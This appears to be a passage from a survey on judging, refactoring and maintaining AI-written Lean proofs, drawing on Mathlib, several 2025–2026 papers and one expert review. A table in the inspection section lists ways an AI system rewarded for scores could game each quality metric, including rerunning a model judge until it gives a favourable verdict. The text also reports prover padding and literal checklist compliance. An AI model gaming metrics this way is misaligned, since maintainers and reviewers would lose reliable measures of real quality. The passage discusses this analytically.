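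| Proofs that are larger with their claims than without | 13% | 26% | 40% |
| Share of available compression achieved | 73% | 61% | 31% |
| The same share in proofs without automation | 86% | 82% | 55% |
| Unused hypotheses, median project | 8% | 14% | 12% |

To find how much a proof could be compressed, Aryal removed every claim from it and looked for repeated pieces. Naming each repeated piece whose name shortens the proof overall gives a shorter version, and the table shows the share of that saving that the author's own claims could achieve. OpenAI's model did badly because it named many facts that it used only once and left many repeated pieces unnamed.

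The row for proofs without automation is the fairer comparison. Tactics such as `omega`, which settles simple arithmetic, generate long, repetitive arguments in the proof term, and an author can't name the parts of these arguments. Such tactics appear in 21% of OpenAI's proofs and 4% of Mathlib's. Excluding those proofs narrows the gap but doesn't close it. The unused hypotheses aren't evidence against the AI, since the human research projects have slightly more of them.

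These differences are smaller than they sound. Aryal's averages imply that the claims make a typical OpenAI proof about 2.5% larger and a typical Mathlib proof about 1% smaller. A shorter proof isn't always easier to read. Euclid's proof would be smaller without its three claims, but a reader would have to work out that *p* divides 1 from a single dense expression. About three quarters of the claims in Mathlib are used only once, so its contributors evidently value them for something other than saving space.

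The method also overlooks general lemmas, the most valuable kind. It recognises repeated pieces only when they are identical, whereas mathematicians usually state a lemma in general form and apply it to different objects. It can also flag code that reviewers accepted. Mathlib's proof that the Cartan matrix of *E*₈ has determinant 1 has a size of 561,653 without its claims, and could shrink to 21,052. But a tactic generated most of that proof, and few people would want to read it.

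Machine-written proofs can also look less like Mathlib's just because Mathlib's contributors have changed their habits. Mathlib recently replaced the `omega` tactic with `lia`, which does the same job. Aryal measured how far OpenAI's mix of proof steps was from Mathlib's, and the distance rose from 280 to 316 bits when the two tactics were counted as different.

### Rebuilding results from first principles

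AI systems may produce all these extra facts because they derive things afresh when they could cite a known result. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, looked for this habit in written proofs of all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*. Claude Opus 4.6 proved each proposition three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra proved each once, using only the definitions, postulates, common notions and earlier propositions. Li and colleagues compared the models' citations with those in Thomas Heath's standard English edition.

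About 40% of Claude Opus's citations were to definitions, postulates and common notions, compared with 13% of Heath's. Li and colleagues measured the similarity of two proofs by dividing the number of citations found in both by the number found in either. It averaged 0.68 between runs of Claude Opus, and 0.37 between a run and Heath.

Proposition 18 of Book V shows the habit clearly. It states that if *a* is to *b* as *c* is to *d*, then *a* + *b* is to *b* as *c* + *d* is to *d*. Heath's proof cites three earlier propositions, while the AI proof cites none of them and works directly from Euclid's definition of equal ratios.

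Part of the gap may arise because Li and colleagues told the models to list everything they used, while Heath often does not. An AI judge found that about 68% of the Claude Opus proofs followed Heath's argument and differed only in how detailed their citations were. But even when Li and colleagues ignored definitions and axioms, the models tended to cite earlier propositions than Heath did.

Li and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra to prefer later, more developed propositions, but this had a negligible effect. They studied only proofs in ordinary language, so their result doesn't establish that AI systems behave the same way in Lean. It still gives the recipient of a Lean proof a reason to check for lemmas that prove what Mathlib already contains, since these add code to maintain but no new result to cite.

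### What an expert reviewer finds

People who know the library can spot such duplicates. They can also judge the quality of definitions, which none of the counts measures well. *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (Ilin and Nugent, 2026) follows one AI-written proof through two expert reviews. The proof is of a theorem of Alexander Grothendieck about sheaf cohomology, a sequence of groups that measure how local information on a space fails to fit together. The theorem says that, for a broad class of spaces, every group numbered above the dimension of the space is zero.

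They wrote the formal statement themselves, using only Mathlib's definitions, and gave Claude Code a textbook proof to follow. After nine days of work, Claude Code had about 5,000 lines with no `sorry`. One of the pair, a Lean expert, then spent a week reviewing the code as if it were library code. AI agents spent two weeks responding to the review, and the same expert reviewed the code again.

The proof had the right overall shape, but the agent had written 62 definitions of its own, and the reviewer considered only one of them well done. That one extended to closed sets a construction that Mathlib already had for open sets, and it came with a good set of basic results. Several of the others were useless or harmful:

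- One definition gave a new name to the statement that *n* is less than the dimension of the space. Tactics such as `simp` look at how a goal is written, so hiding a simple inequality behind a name can make them fail.
- Another duplicated a definition in Mathlib under a name that mentioned cohomology and colimits, although it had nothing to do with either.
- A third covered exactly the case this proof needed, sheaves of abelian groups on a topological space. Anyone who wanted the same construction for sheaves of rings would have to start again or translate every result.

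The theorems were too narrow in a similar way. The agent sometimes set out to prove that *x* = *y*, noticed that it needed only "if *x* = 0 then *y* = 0", and proved that instead. This is efficient for the proof at hand, but it leaves other people with a weaker lemma.

After the first review, the agents fixed the file names and made every generalisation the reviewer had specifically requested. They found very few other improvements on their own, and their definitions were no better than before. The reviewer had also asked for an interface to cohomology so that other files would no longer need to unfold its definition. The agents added a lemma whenever a proof needed one, which produced a file of almost 800 lines, whereas a person would have chosen a few central properties. Ilin and Nugent conclude that agents can follow an instruction when there is a clear way to check that it has been completed,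 but can't yet anticipate what future users will need.

The review covered one theorem and had one reviewer, an author who knew which version was which, and the models date from spring 2026. The reviewer still found faults that a count could easily miss. Asher and Pellegrino counted definitions with fewer than three theorems about them, which might indicate a missing interface. Mathlib does worst by that measure, with 57% of its definitions falling short, while the AI-generated libraries range from 30 to 54%.

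### Language models as reviewers

Experts can't read everything, so some projects now use language models to look for the same faults. In October 2026, Kim Morrison and Rémy Degenne published a set of quality indicators for Lean libraries. According to Asher and Pellegrino, some indicators use a model to search Mathlib, Tau Ceti and several other libraries for duplicates and unnecessary hypotheses in theorems. Others are counts, such as how often proofs unfold a definition outside the file that contains it, which is a sign of tight coupling.

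Finding unnecessary hypotheses is a good task for a model because Lean can confirm many of the ones it reports. If the proof still compiles after someone deletes the hypothesis, the model was right. If the proof fails, the hypothesis may still be unnecessary, since a different proof might not use it. The model reads one declaration or file at a time, so it can't assess how a whole library fits together.

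The ability to judge overall quality is harder to test. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for written proofs, points out that mathematicians disagree about elegance and that the right amount of detail depends on the reader. *ProofJudge* (Caldwell, 2026) uses decisions that Mathlib's reviewers had already made, so it doesn't have to define quality. Its 218 test pairs each contain the first submitted version of a declaration and the revised version that Mathlib accepted.

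A language model that can search Mathlib scores each version separately. It gives a score from 1 to 10 for each of five criteria: use of the library, use of automation, clarity of structure, quality of the statement and adherence to Mathlib's conventions. The scores match the reviewers' decision if the accepted version has the higher total.

Claude Sonnet 5 agreed in 80.8% of pairs, at $1.39 each. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the cheapest of the six models, agreed in 63.5%, at about three cents each. Guessing would give 50%. In one pair, the original proof rebuilt a result already in Mathlib, while the accepted version cited it in a single line. Every model lowered the original's score in every run.

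These figures may somewhat overstate how well the models judge proofs. Claude Sonnet 5, the best judge, had also selected the pairs for the test. The accepted versions are public in Mathlib, so some models may have seen them in training. The scores were also unstable. When Caldwell ran the same model again, between a fifth and nearly half of its verdicts changed. A single run is therefore too unreliable to decide about a particular proof, but it can help find places that deserve a closer look.

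### A short inspection

A recipient with a day to spend could proceed as follows:

1. **Read the new definitions.** For each one, search Mathlib for an existing version. Check that the name describes the object, that the file proves its basic properties, and that the definition isn't limited to the case this proof needs.
2. **Open the longest proofs.** Look for inline claims whose statements make sense outside the proof, since those could have been lemmas. For a single theorem, Mathlib's archive is a fairer standard than the main library.
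3. **Try to use something.** Create a new file, import the project and cite two or three of its lemmas. Private declarations, missing instances and awkward arguments will soon become obvious.
4. **Ask a language model for specific faults.** Have it look for duplicates of Mathlib results and unnecessary hypotheses, run it several times, and check what it reports in Lean.

An author who knows the measures can score better on most of them without improving the code, and so can an AI system rewarded for good scores.

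| Measure | How to game it |
|---|---|
| Inline claims | Turn every claim into a lemma that nobody else would cite |
| Proof length | Cut proofs at arbitrary points, or hide the reasoning behind powerful tactics |
| Instances | Register instances that nobody needs |
| Private declarations | Make everything public, including leftovers from earlier drafts |
| Explicit arguments | Make arguments implicit even where Lean can't infer them |
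| Text used once | Merge single-use lemmas into one long proof |
| Compression inside proofs | Remove claims that help the reader but have only one use |
| Language model's score | Run the model until it gives a good verdict |
| Expert's checklist | Satisfy each item literally, as with the 800-line cohomology file |

Some of these tricks can be detected because they make another measure worse. Merging single-use lemmas into a long proof improves the figure for text used once but usually increases the number of inline claims, and splitting the proof up again has the opposite effect. Ilin and Nugent also had an agent shorten their project while keeping it compiling. The agent removed real redundancy, but the reviewer still found the files on colimits hard to read because they contained a dozen definitions that only one proof could use.

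## Breaking a long machine-written proof into reusable lemmas

Someone who receives a badly organised proof can refactor it, which means reorganising the code without changing what it proves. This is safer for proofs than for most programs, because Lean rejects any rewrite that no longer proves the theorem, whereas programmers rely on tests to reveal mistakes. An AI system can therefore try thousands of rewrites and keep only those that compile. Deciding which of them are improvements is harder. Researchers first judged rewrites by length, which is easy to measure, and have since tried to produce lemmas that other proofs could cite.

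### Why machine-written proofs are so long

Many AI provers learn through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a theorem and receives a reward if its proof compiles in Lean. A proof with fifty unnecessary steps earns the same reward as one without them. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Seed-Prover, whose Lean proof of the first problem at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad runs to 4,357 lines and has 16 times as many characters as the corresponding proof in ordinary language.

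Macbeth (2025), in *Proofs and the tools they use*, cleaned up several AI-generated solutions to competition problems by hand and found that much of the code was irrelevant. The models had spelled out steps that tactics such as `linarith`, which combines known inequalities to prove a new one, could have handled automatically. One of the cleaned-up solutions only clears the denominators and solves a linear equation. Macbeth also recalls a nightmare that the mathematician Alex Kontorovich described in 2023, in which an AI proves the Riemann hypothesis in a million incomprehensible lines and mathematicians spend the rest of their lives trying to understand them.

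The reward doesn't encourage lemmas either. In *Proof-Refactor*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that a long proof can compile even if the prover leaves a reusable argument buried in it or defines an object that Mathlib already has. A lemma mostly benefits people who write later proofs, and their convenience doesn't affect the reward. One would expect this kind of training to produce the high rates of inline claims that Asher and Pellegrino found across AI-generated libraries.

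### Making proofs shorter

*ImProver* (Ahuja, Avigad and colleagues, 2025) defines the general task as taking a correct proof and finding another correct proof that scores better on a numerical measure. The system gave GPT-4o the original proof with the current goal written out after every step, plus examples, relevant documentation and any error messages from Lean. It reduced the number of tactics by 21% on average, compared with less than 4% for GPT-4o without this extra help. Only about a third of the proofs got shorter, but those shrank by more than half.

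ImProver could also optimise for "declarativity", the share of a proof's tactics that are `have`, on the idea that a proof is easier to follow if it states its intermediate facts. The paper warns that a model could score well by adding claims that the argument never uses, and its system relied on human-written examples to discourage this. ImProver treated inline claims as a sign of good structure, whereas Asher and Pellegrino see large numbers of them as a problem. Both views are reasonable, because a few well-chosen claims can make a proof clearer, but its main idea can be hard to find among forty of them.

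To shorten the long proofs that AI provers write, Gu and colleagues trained ProofOptimizer, a small language model with 7 billion parameters, on 145,000 proofs. The model proposed shorter versions, and Lean discarded the invalid ones. The model then trained on the remaining rewrites that were at least 20% shorter, so nobody had to supply examples of good refactoring.

ProofOptimizer shortens a new proof by first using a simple program to delete tactics that do nothing. It then generates many rewrites, keeps the shortest valid one and starts again from there. After eight rounds, proofs from miniF2F, a collection of school-level competition problems, were 87% shorter on average. Proofs from PutnamBench, which uses problems from the Putnam competition for university students, were 57% shorter. One Putnam proof went from 1,097 tokens to 76. Seed-Prover's four Olympiad proofs shrank by about half,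 but the proof of the first problem was still more than 20,000 tokens long.

Most of the shorter proofs also compiled faster, but a few became much slower because the model had replaced an efficient argument with a brute-force check of every case, which is shorter to write. When Gu and colleagues had the system minimise estimated checking time instead, the slow proofs disappeared and the proofs became slightly longer.

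*Lean Refactor* (Lu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) got better results by giving an existing language model a searchable collection of 9,237 refactoring strategies, each with instructions on when and how to apply it, instead of training a new model. This shortened competition proofs by more than 70%, but proofs from research projects by only a little over 20%. The research proofs depend on many more lemmas in Mathlib and in their own projects, so a model has more to read before it can simplify them. Many also had human authors, so they probably contained less padding to remove.

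*ImProver 2* (Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues, 2026) tries to reward structure as well as brevity. Its modularity measure counts the nontrivial subproofs within a proof, but these are usually inline claims rather than lemmas. One of the paper's examples shows that a higher count can mean little. The original proof shows that one system of logic is weaker than another by citing a library lemma and checking that the axioms of the first are among those of the second. The supposedly more modular version has two inline claims, one stating the fact about the axioms and the other merely restating the library lemma for these two systems.

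Another measure in *ImProver 2* gives a proof a higher score if it names fewer library lemmas. A model can raise this score by using a tactic that finds the lemmas automatically. The proof then depends on the library just as much, but the reader can see less of how it does so. *ImProver 2* describes its measures as proxies and does not test whether maintainers prefer the resulting proofs.

### Extracting lemmas in four phases

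Fu and colleagues instead based their system, Proof-Refactor, on how people tidy a formal proof. Once the proof compiles, an experienced author looks for parts that might be useful elsewhere, states them more generally, proves the new statements and rewrites the original proof to cite them. Claude Opus 4.6 carries out these steps in Lean, querying a second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, about what to extract and how to state it.

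1. **Extract fragments.** Gemini reads the proof and suggests fragments. A custom tactic copies each one into a separate theorem, called a scaffold, which keeps only the variables and assumptions that the fragment uses.
2. **Design lemmas.** Claude groups similar scaffolds and searches Mathlib for related results. Gemini then proposes general statements, which Claude reviews and adds to the file without proofs.
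3. **Prove them.** Claude proves the scaffolds and the new lemmas, using the original fragments as a guide.
4. **Rewrite the original proof.** Claude replaces the old fragments with calls to the new lemmas and deletes the scaffolds.

Each phase runs in a new session that starts from the previous phase's Lean file, so the context doesn't contain a long history of error messages when Claude designs a lemma.

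Fu and colleagues illustrate extraction with a proof that the intersection of two sets doesn't depend on their order. Here is a slightly shorter version:

```
theorem inter_swap (A B : Set ℕ) : A ∩ B = B ∩ A := by
  ext x
  constructor
  · intro h
    exact ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
  · intro h
    exact ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The tactic `ext` turns the equation into the claim that an arbitrary element *x* belongs to the left side exactly when it belongs to the right. `constructor` splits this claim into two directions, and the proof of each swaps the two halves of an "and", as `swap_and` did earlier.

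Extraction produces two scaffolds. One says that if *x* is in *A* ∩ *B* then it is in *B* ∩ *A*, and the other says the converse. The published example stops there, but the two statements are the same except that *A* and *B* have changed places, so a single lemma can replace both:

```
lemma mem_inter_swap {α : Type*} {A B : Set α} {x : α}
    (h : x ∈ A ∩ B) : x ∈ B ∩ A :=
  ⟨h.2, h.1⟩

theorem inter_swap (A B : Set ℕ) : A ∩ B = B ∩ A := by
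  ext x
  exact ⟨mem_inter_swap, mem_inter_swap⟩
```

The new lemma is also more general because it covers sets of any kind of object, not only sets of natural numbers. In practice, a good refactoring would delete all of this code, because Mathlib already contains the theorem.

Programmers call the first phase "extract function", and many code editors automate it. Fu and colleagues cite a similar tool for mathematics, REFACTOR, a 2024 system that trained a neural network to find parts of proofs in the formal language Metamath that could stand as separate theorems. They argue that extraction alone leaves a fragment as specific as it was in the original proof, and that someone still has to design a statement worth citing. If that statement is too general, it is false and the third phase fails, but Lean does not flag a statement that is too narrow.

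### What the test found

Fu and colleagues tested the system on 96 AI-written proofs of PutnamBench problems, most of them 50 to 500 lines long, and 12 proofs of problems from the 2025 Putnam competition. The baseline was Claude Code with a refactoring command that also includes an instruction to extract clean, general lemmas. Both systems used Claude Opus 4.6.

A language model scored every refactored proof from 1 to 5 on five criteria. Its instructions were to ignore the number of lemmas and the length of the proof, and to mark down unused lemmas and those that merely wrap another lemma. The "signature quality" criterion covers whether the statements of the new lemmas are natural, general and free of unnecessary assumptions.

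| Measure | PutnamBench: baseline | PutnamBench: Proof-Refactor | Putnam 2025: baseline | Putnam 2025: Proof-Refactor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.75 | 4.19 | 3.96 | 4.27 |
| Signature quality | 3.46 | 4.14 | 3.76 | 4.28 |
| Human readability | 3.67 | 4.18 | 3.99 | 4.26 |
| Structure | 3.80 | 4.21 | 4.01 | 4.31 |
| Reuse | 3.84 | 4.24 | 4.00 | 4.29 |
| Tactic quality | 3.97 | 4.19 | 4.04 | 4.22 |
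| Reduction in words | 4.0% | 6.5% | 8.3% | 4.5% |

Signature quality improved most on both sets, which is consistent with Proof-Refactor having a separate phase for designing statements. On the 2025 problems, Proof-Refactor scored higher than the baseline even though it removed fewer words.

However, the scores depend on the judge. People reviewed 28 of the problems using the same criteria, and the judge preferred the same version as they did in 21 (75%). That rate is within the range Caldwell found when comparing language models with Mathlib's reviewers. It is clearly better than guessing, but 28 problems are too few to distinguish a fairly good judge from a mediocre one.

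It is also unclear what caused the improvement, because Proof-Refactor could consult Gemini and the baseline could not. When Fu and colleagues removed Gemini and repeated the test on the 2025 problems and 48 from PutnamBench, an average gain of 0.31 became a loss of 0.55. So the four phases weren't enough by themselves. Fu and colleagues think Claude becomes overloaded when it has to design lemmas and deal with Lean in the same session. Gemini might also be better at designing lemmas, or any second opinion might help. Giving the baseline access to Gemini would help separate these explanations.

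In the same experiment, even with Gemini, Proof-Refactor did worse on 52% of the problems and better on only 39%, so a minority of large improvements must account for the positive average. It is unclear whether these figures compare the refactored proofs with the originals or with the baseline. The paper says the originals, but the gains it lists for the five criteria are identical to the gains over the baseline in the main PutnamBench test. In either case, a recipient should compare each refactored proof with the alternatives before accepting it.

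The system works on one self-contained file at a time and can only add declarations, so nobody has yet shown that it could reorganise a project with thousands of files. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a project that tidies its code during formalization, using an agent that rewrites proofs to follow Mathlib's conventions without changing any statement. This may be more practical for a large project than reorganising everything at the end.

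### Three versions of a Putnam proof

Problem B6 from the 1968 Putnam competition shows the difference between moving code into a lemma and finding a good lemma. A set is compact if, whenever a collection of open sets covers it, finitely many of those sets also cover it. The problem is to show that, for any sequence *K*₀, *K*₁, *K*₂, … of compact sets of rational numbers, some compact set of rationals is not contained in any of them.

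The proof supposes that there is such a sequence and looks for a set that it misses:

- For each *n*, choose a rational number *q*ₙ that is within 1/(*n* + 1) of 0 but outside *K*ₙ.
- The numbers *q*ₙ converge to 0, so the set *S* containing 0 and all of them is compact.
- *S* doesn't fit inside any *K*ₙ, because *q*ₙ belongs to *S* but not to *K*ₙ.

The original AI-written proof takes 86 lines. Much of it shows that *S* is compact directly from the definition, by taking an arbitrary collection of open sets and constructing a finite selection that covers *S*. The details about indices and distances make the three steps hard to see.

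The baseline moved this argument into a private lemma almost unchanged, giving 84 lines. The lemma applies only to sequences of rational numbers that approach 0, with the *n*th term within 1/(*n* + 1) of 0. The main proof is easier to read, but it is hard to imagine anyone else citing the lemma.

Proof-Refactor's version has 52 lines and two new lemmas. The first is that every nonempty open set of rationals contains a point outside any given compact set. The second is that, in any space with a suitable notion of distance, a sequence converges to a point if its *n*th term is always within 1/(*n* + 1) of that point. Mathlib already has a theorem that a convergent sequence and its limit form a compact set, so the proof no longer needs the long argument about open sets.

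Another published example is less impressive. Problem A2 from 1971 asks for every polynomial *P* such that *P*(0) = 0 and *P*(*x*² + 1) = *P*(*x*)² + 1. The solution shows that *P*(*x*) = *x* at every term of the sequence 0, 1, 2, 5, 26, …, in which each term is one more than the square of the previous term. Proof-Refactor extracted four lemmas, and three are about sequences that follow this rule. They make the main proof easier to follow, but only the fourth, a general fact about the roots of polynomials, has much chance of being useful elsewhere.

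### When a lemma makes the text shorter

Suppose an argument takes 12 lines when written as a lemma, including the lemma's statement, and a proof can cite the lemma in one line.

| Times used | Written out each time | As a lemma |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 lines | 13 lines |
| 2 | 24 lines | 14 lines |
| 5 | 60 lines | 17 lines |

As with inline claims, a single use only adds length: here one line, however long the argument is.

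This explains why the baseline barely shortened the Putnam proof. Proof-Refactor also used each of its lemmas only once, yet it saved 34 lines. The calculation assumes that an argument stays the same when it becomes a lemma, but Proof-Refactor replaced a long argument with a theorem from Mathlib. Lemmas can therefore shorten a proof by removing repetition or by connecting the proof to existing theorems.

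### Compression as a measure of comprehensibility

These two kinds of saving are central to Letovsky's (2026) proposal in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*. In the 1980s, Letovsky wrote a doctoral thesis on how a computer might understand programs. His system searched a program for patterns from a library and replaced each one with what was in effect a subroutine call. He hoped this would make the program shorter and easier to understand.

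Letovsky suggests judging proofs by their size relative to a shared library of definitions and theorems. A proof that uses groups doesn't have to define a group, because the library already does. An author can compress the proof further by finding repeated patterns in it and naming them. Letovsky acknowledges that qualities other than size may matter, but argues that elegance, simplicity and abstraction often make a proof smaller.

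Someone could cheat by adding the whole of Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to the library, which would reduce the proof relative to that library to a single citation. Letovsky's proposal draws on the minimum description length principle, which avoids this by counting the size of the library as well. The best library is the one that minimises the combined size of the library and everything written with it, so a definition is worth including if it saves more space than it takes up.

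Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression is all you need*, apply a similar idea to the whole of Mathlib. They use three measurements for each definition or theorem:

- **Wrapped length** is the number of tokens in its Lean source.
- **Unwrapped length** is the number of basic symbols left after replacing every reference with what it refers to, and repeating this until only Lean's built-in concepts remain.
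- **Depth** is the length of the longest chain of references leading down to those concepts.

Suppose one definition refers ten times to basic concepts, a second refers ten times to the first, and a theorem refers ten times to the second. Their unwrapped lengths are 10, 100 and 1,000, and their depths are 1, 2 and 3, but each is written with only about ten references.

Mathlib follows this pattern. At depths up to about 300, the median wrapped length stays between about 50 and 120 tokens, while the median unwrapped length roughly doubles with each level. The longest entry, a theorem in algebraic geometry, would have about 10¹⁰⁴ symbols if fully unwrapped.

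Aksenov and colleagues compare this to the way people write numbers. With only the symbol 1, writing 999,999 takes 999,999 symbols. Adding symbols for 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 reduces that to 54, nine of each of the six symbols. Arbitrary strings of letters are much harder to abbreviate because there are too many of them. They prove that if the number of abbreviations grows only polynomially with their length, some strings cannot be shortened by more than a constant factor. Mathlib's measurements look more like those for numbers. They conclude that the mathematics people value is a small, unusually compressible part of everything one could formally prove.

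They also suggest two ratios that might help AI systems find interesting mathematics. One divides unwrapped length by wrapped length to show how much existing definitions help. The other divides the wrapped length of a proof by that of its statement, so it is high for theorems that are easy to state but hard to prove.

The second ratio would be a bad guide to refactoring. A 20-token statement with a 2,000-token proof scores 100. Moving all but 100 tokens of the proof into lemmas lowers the score to 5, although the theorem is just as interesting. Padding the proof with useless claims would raise the score. Aksenov and colleagues note other ways to inflate it, and they haven't yet compared their measures with mathematicians' opinions. Their results show that good mathematics is compressible, but not that the most compressed proof is the best one to read.

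### Where shorter isn't clearer

The shortest version of a proof can be hard to follow, since it may rely on tactics such as `simp` that hide their steps. Aksenov and colleagues count each call to such a tactic as a single token, so their wrapped length doesn't include the hidden steps.

Automation isn't always a problem. Macbeth favours proofs with a few large steps, each using a tactic that does a well-defined job, because they are easy for people to read even though they are hard to write. One example comes from the 1983 Olympiad, where the problem is to show that the sides *a*, *b* and *c* of a triangle satisfy

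*a*²*b*(*a* − *b*) + *b*²*c*(*b* − *c*) + *c*²*a*(*c* − *a*) ≥ 0.

Macbeth's proof starts from the expression

(*a* + *b* − *c*)(*c* + *a* − *b*)(*c* − *a*)² + (*b* + *c* − *a*)(*a* + *b* − *c*)(*a* − *b*)² + (*c* + *a* − *b*)(*b* + *c* − *a*)(*b* − *c*)².

This can't be negative, since the sum of any two sides of a triangle is greater than the third. Expanding it and dividing by 2 gives the left side of the inequality. A reader can see what each step does and leave the algebra to Lean. But the proof doesn't show how anyone would think of that expression, which a longer proof might.

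A proof's size relative to a library also depends on the reader. Citing Mathlib's theorem about convergent sequences makes the Putnam proof clearer to someone who knows what compactness is. A student who doesn't would have to learn the concept first, and may find the longer argument from the definition more useful.

Lemmas used only once are the clearest case where extra length can help. If a 200-line proof divides into ten steps of 20 lines, turning each step into a lemma adds ten lines of citations. A reader can then see the plan in those ten lines and open only the lemmas that seem doubtful. Each lemma also lists its assumptions. In the original proof, any step could depend on anything established earlier, so checking step seven might require reading the first six. Fu and colleagues allow for this in their scoring criteria, which accept a single-use lemma if it "exposes real structure".

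Some proofs won't compress much, whatever their author does. Aksenov and colleagues give the example of a long, randomly chosen logical formula that no assignment of true and false can satisfy. The shortest proof that it can't be satisfied may amount to checking an enormous number of cases. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) suggests that the subject matters too, with a self-contained system of reusable lemmas harder to achieve in analysis than in algebra. If a machine-written proof stays long after several attempts at refactoring, the theorem may be the reason.

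For a proof that does have some structure to recover, trying to reduce its length helps remove redundant steps and repeated arguments, but length is a poor guide to when to stop. An argument that occurs only once is still worth making into a lemma if its statement makes sense by itself and the main proof doesn't depend on how the argument works. The argument that *S* is compact meets both conditions.

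## Adding proofs to a shared library and keeping them working

A Lean proof that compiles today will keep compiling with the same versions of Lean and Mathlib. Someone who only wants to cite the theorem can record those versions and leave the code alone. Building on the proof is harder, because Lean has a new release every month, Mathlib changes constantly, and a project can use only one version of each. To import two proofs written for different versions into the same file, somebody must first update at least one of them.

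### Why the proof of a true theorem stops compiling

An update can break a proof without casting doubt on the theorem, because the proof refers to other lemmas by name, depends on their exact statements, and uses tactics that draw on the rest of the library.

| Change in the library | Why the proof fails | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| Someone renames a lemma | The old name no longer exists | Substitute the new name |
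| Someone moves or splits a file | The import line points to nothing | Import the new file |
| Someone generalises a lemma | The proof supplies the old condition, not the new one | Derive the new condition from the old |
| Someone changes a definition | Steps that unfolded the old definition no longer work | Use theorems about the object instead |
| `simp` gains a new rule | The goal looks different when the next tactic runs | Rewrite the steps that follow |

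Most repairs are easy. Baanen, Ballard and colleagues (2025), in *Growing Mathlib*, an account of the library's upkeep, report that the vast majority involve only a new name for a theorem or file, or a superficial change of syntax. The last row of the table is harder to foresee. Here is a small example:

```
theorem double_eq (x : ℕ) (h : x + x = 10) :
    x + x + 0 = 10 := by
  simp
  rw [h]
```

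First `simp` removes the `+ 0`. Then `rw`, a version of `rewrite` that also tries `rfl`, replaces *x* + *x* with 10 and closes the goal. Suppose someone later adds a correct and probably useful rule that makes `simp` rewrite *x* + *x* as 2 × *x*. The proof then fails because `rw` can't find *x* + *x* in the goal.

An author can avoid this by replacing both tactics with `simpa using h`, which simplifies the hypothesis `h` as well as the goal and checks that they match. The new rule then changes `h` and the goal in the same way.

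### How Mathlib absorbs change

Mathlib has a linter, a program that checks code for likely problems, to catch this pattern. Baanen and colleagues call tactics such as `simp` "flexible" and tactics such as `rw` "rigid". The linter warns when a rigid tactic is used on something a flexible one left behind.

In 2025 Mathlib defined 26 linters that check each command as an author writes it. Its dependencies supplied 10 more, and another 17 checked the finished library. One linter reports unused variables, including hypotheses that a proof never needs, which the author may be able to remove to get a more general theorem. Another warns about sections that have no end marker. Shared assumptions apply throughout a section, so a missing marker can change the meaning of later statements when somebody moves code between files.

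For renamed lemmas, Mathlib uses the same method that programmers use to retire part of an interface. Suppose a contributor wants to call `exists_prime_factor` by the name `exists_prime_dvd` instead. The contributor leaves the old name in place as an alias:

```
@[deprecated (since := "2026-12-01")]
alias exists_prime_factor := exists_prime_dvd
```

After a renaming, the old name stays as an alias for several months. Euclid's proof still compiles, and Lean shows a warning that gives the new name. Lean reads import lines before it can issue such a warning, so when a file moves, the old file remains as a pointer to the new one.

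Aliases can't help when contributors redesign a definition. Mathlib used to have a single structure for a commutative monoid (a set with an operation like addition) with a compatible ordering, and similar combined structures for groups and stricter orderings. The number of combinations kept growing, and Lean had to search through them. Yuyang Zhao replaced them with separate components for the algebra, the ordering and the compatibility between them. Baanen and colleagues report that this made the whole library compile 6% faster. But anyone whose theorem mentioned one of the old structures had to rewrite the theorem's statement.

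The largest change was the move from Lean 3 to Lean 4, which is in effect a different language. With the help of an automatic translator, contributors converted about a million lines in ten months. To save time, they used workarounds and marked them with more than 5,000 notes in the code, about 1,500 of which remained in 2025. Programmers call this technical debt, meaning postponed work that causes extra trouble until someone does it. Mathlib publishes a weekly report on the debt it can count, and contributors keep a separate list of problems that are harder to measure.

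### Who may add AI-written code to Mathlib

Every lemma that Mathlib accepts adds to the work of maintaining the library, which is one reason its maintainers review contributions strictly. Anyone may comment on a proposed change. Trusted reviewers can recommend accepting it, and one of about 30 maintainers makes the final decision. Most maintainers also have other jobs. Baanen and colleagues counted about 1,500 open proposals in 2025, and the Lean community's *How to contribute to mathlib* put the number at just under 2,000 that September.

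Mathlib allows AI use, but contributors must name the tools, explain how they used them, and understand and vouch for every line. According to Mathlib's guide, AI-written code failed to meet the library's standards "by a large margin" as of March 2026. Ilin and Nugent's expert reviewer found much the same that spring. Models have improved since then, but contributors must still understand the code, however good the model is.

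The disclosure rule came from a practical need. In a September 2025 discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive, Michael Rothgang, who co-wrote *Growing Mathlib*, said he would look for different problems depending on what help an author had received. Another participant thought labels were irrelevant, since maintainers could ban people who flooded them with bad code.

Other open-source projects have the same difficulty. Rust Blog's *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* (2026) explains that the Rust project adopted formal rules in August because polished code no longer shows that its author made an effort or understood the problem, and because code has become easier to write, which has worsened an existing shortage of reviewers.

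Under Mathlib's rules, someone who receives a million-line proof that nobody has read can't contribute it, but could contribute a few of its lemmas after studying them. Mathlib's guide suggests a separate repository for people who want to move quickly or whose subject the maintainers don't know well. This will suit many people who receive such proofs. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, distinguish verifying a one-off result from building a reusable library, and write mainly for people who want to do the first.

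### Repairing proofs by machine

Researchers were already studying broken proofs when people still wrote nearly all proofs themselves. *QED at Large*, a 2020 survey by Talia Ringer and colleagues, covered design for change and proof repair. Design for change means writing proofs so that likely changes break as little as possible, as the Liquid Tensor Experiment did with Ext. Proof repair means fixing what breaks anyway, ideally with a tool that works out the fix from the difference between the old and new versions. Baanen and colleagues cite repair tools of this kind for two other proof assistants, Isabelle and Rocq.

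General-purpose AI agents can attempt any kind of repair because Lean's error messages show what failed, but in 2025 they still had trouble with large changes. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes using Claude Code to formalize a paper about concurrent programs. The agent replaced a basic type throughout the project, but only under close supervision and after a failed attempt. When core definitions changed, it often kept trying the same few fixes.

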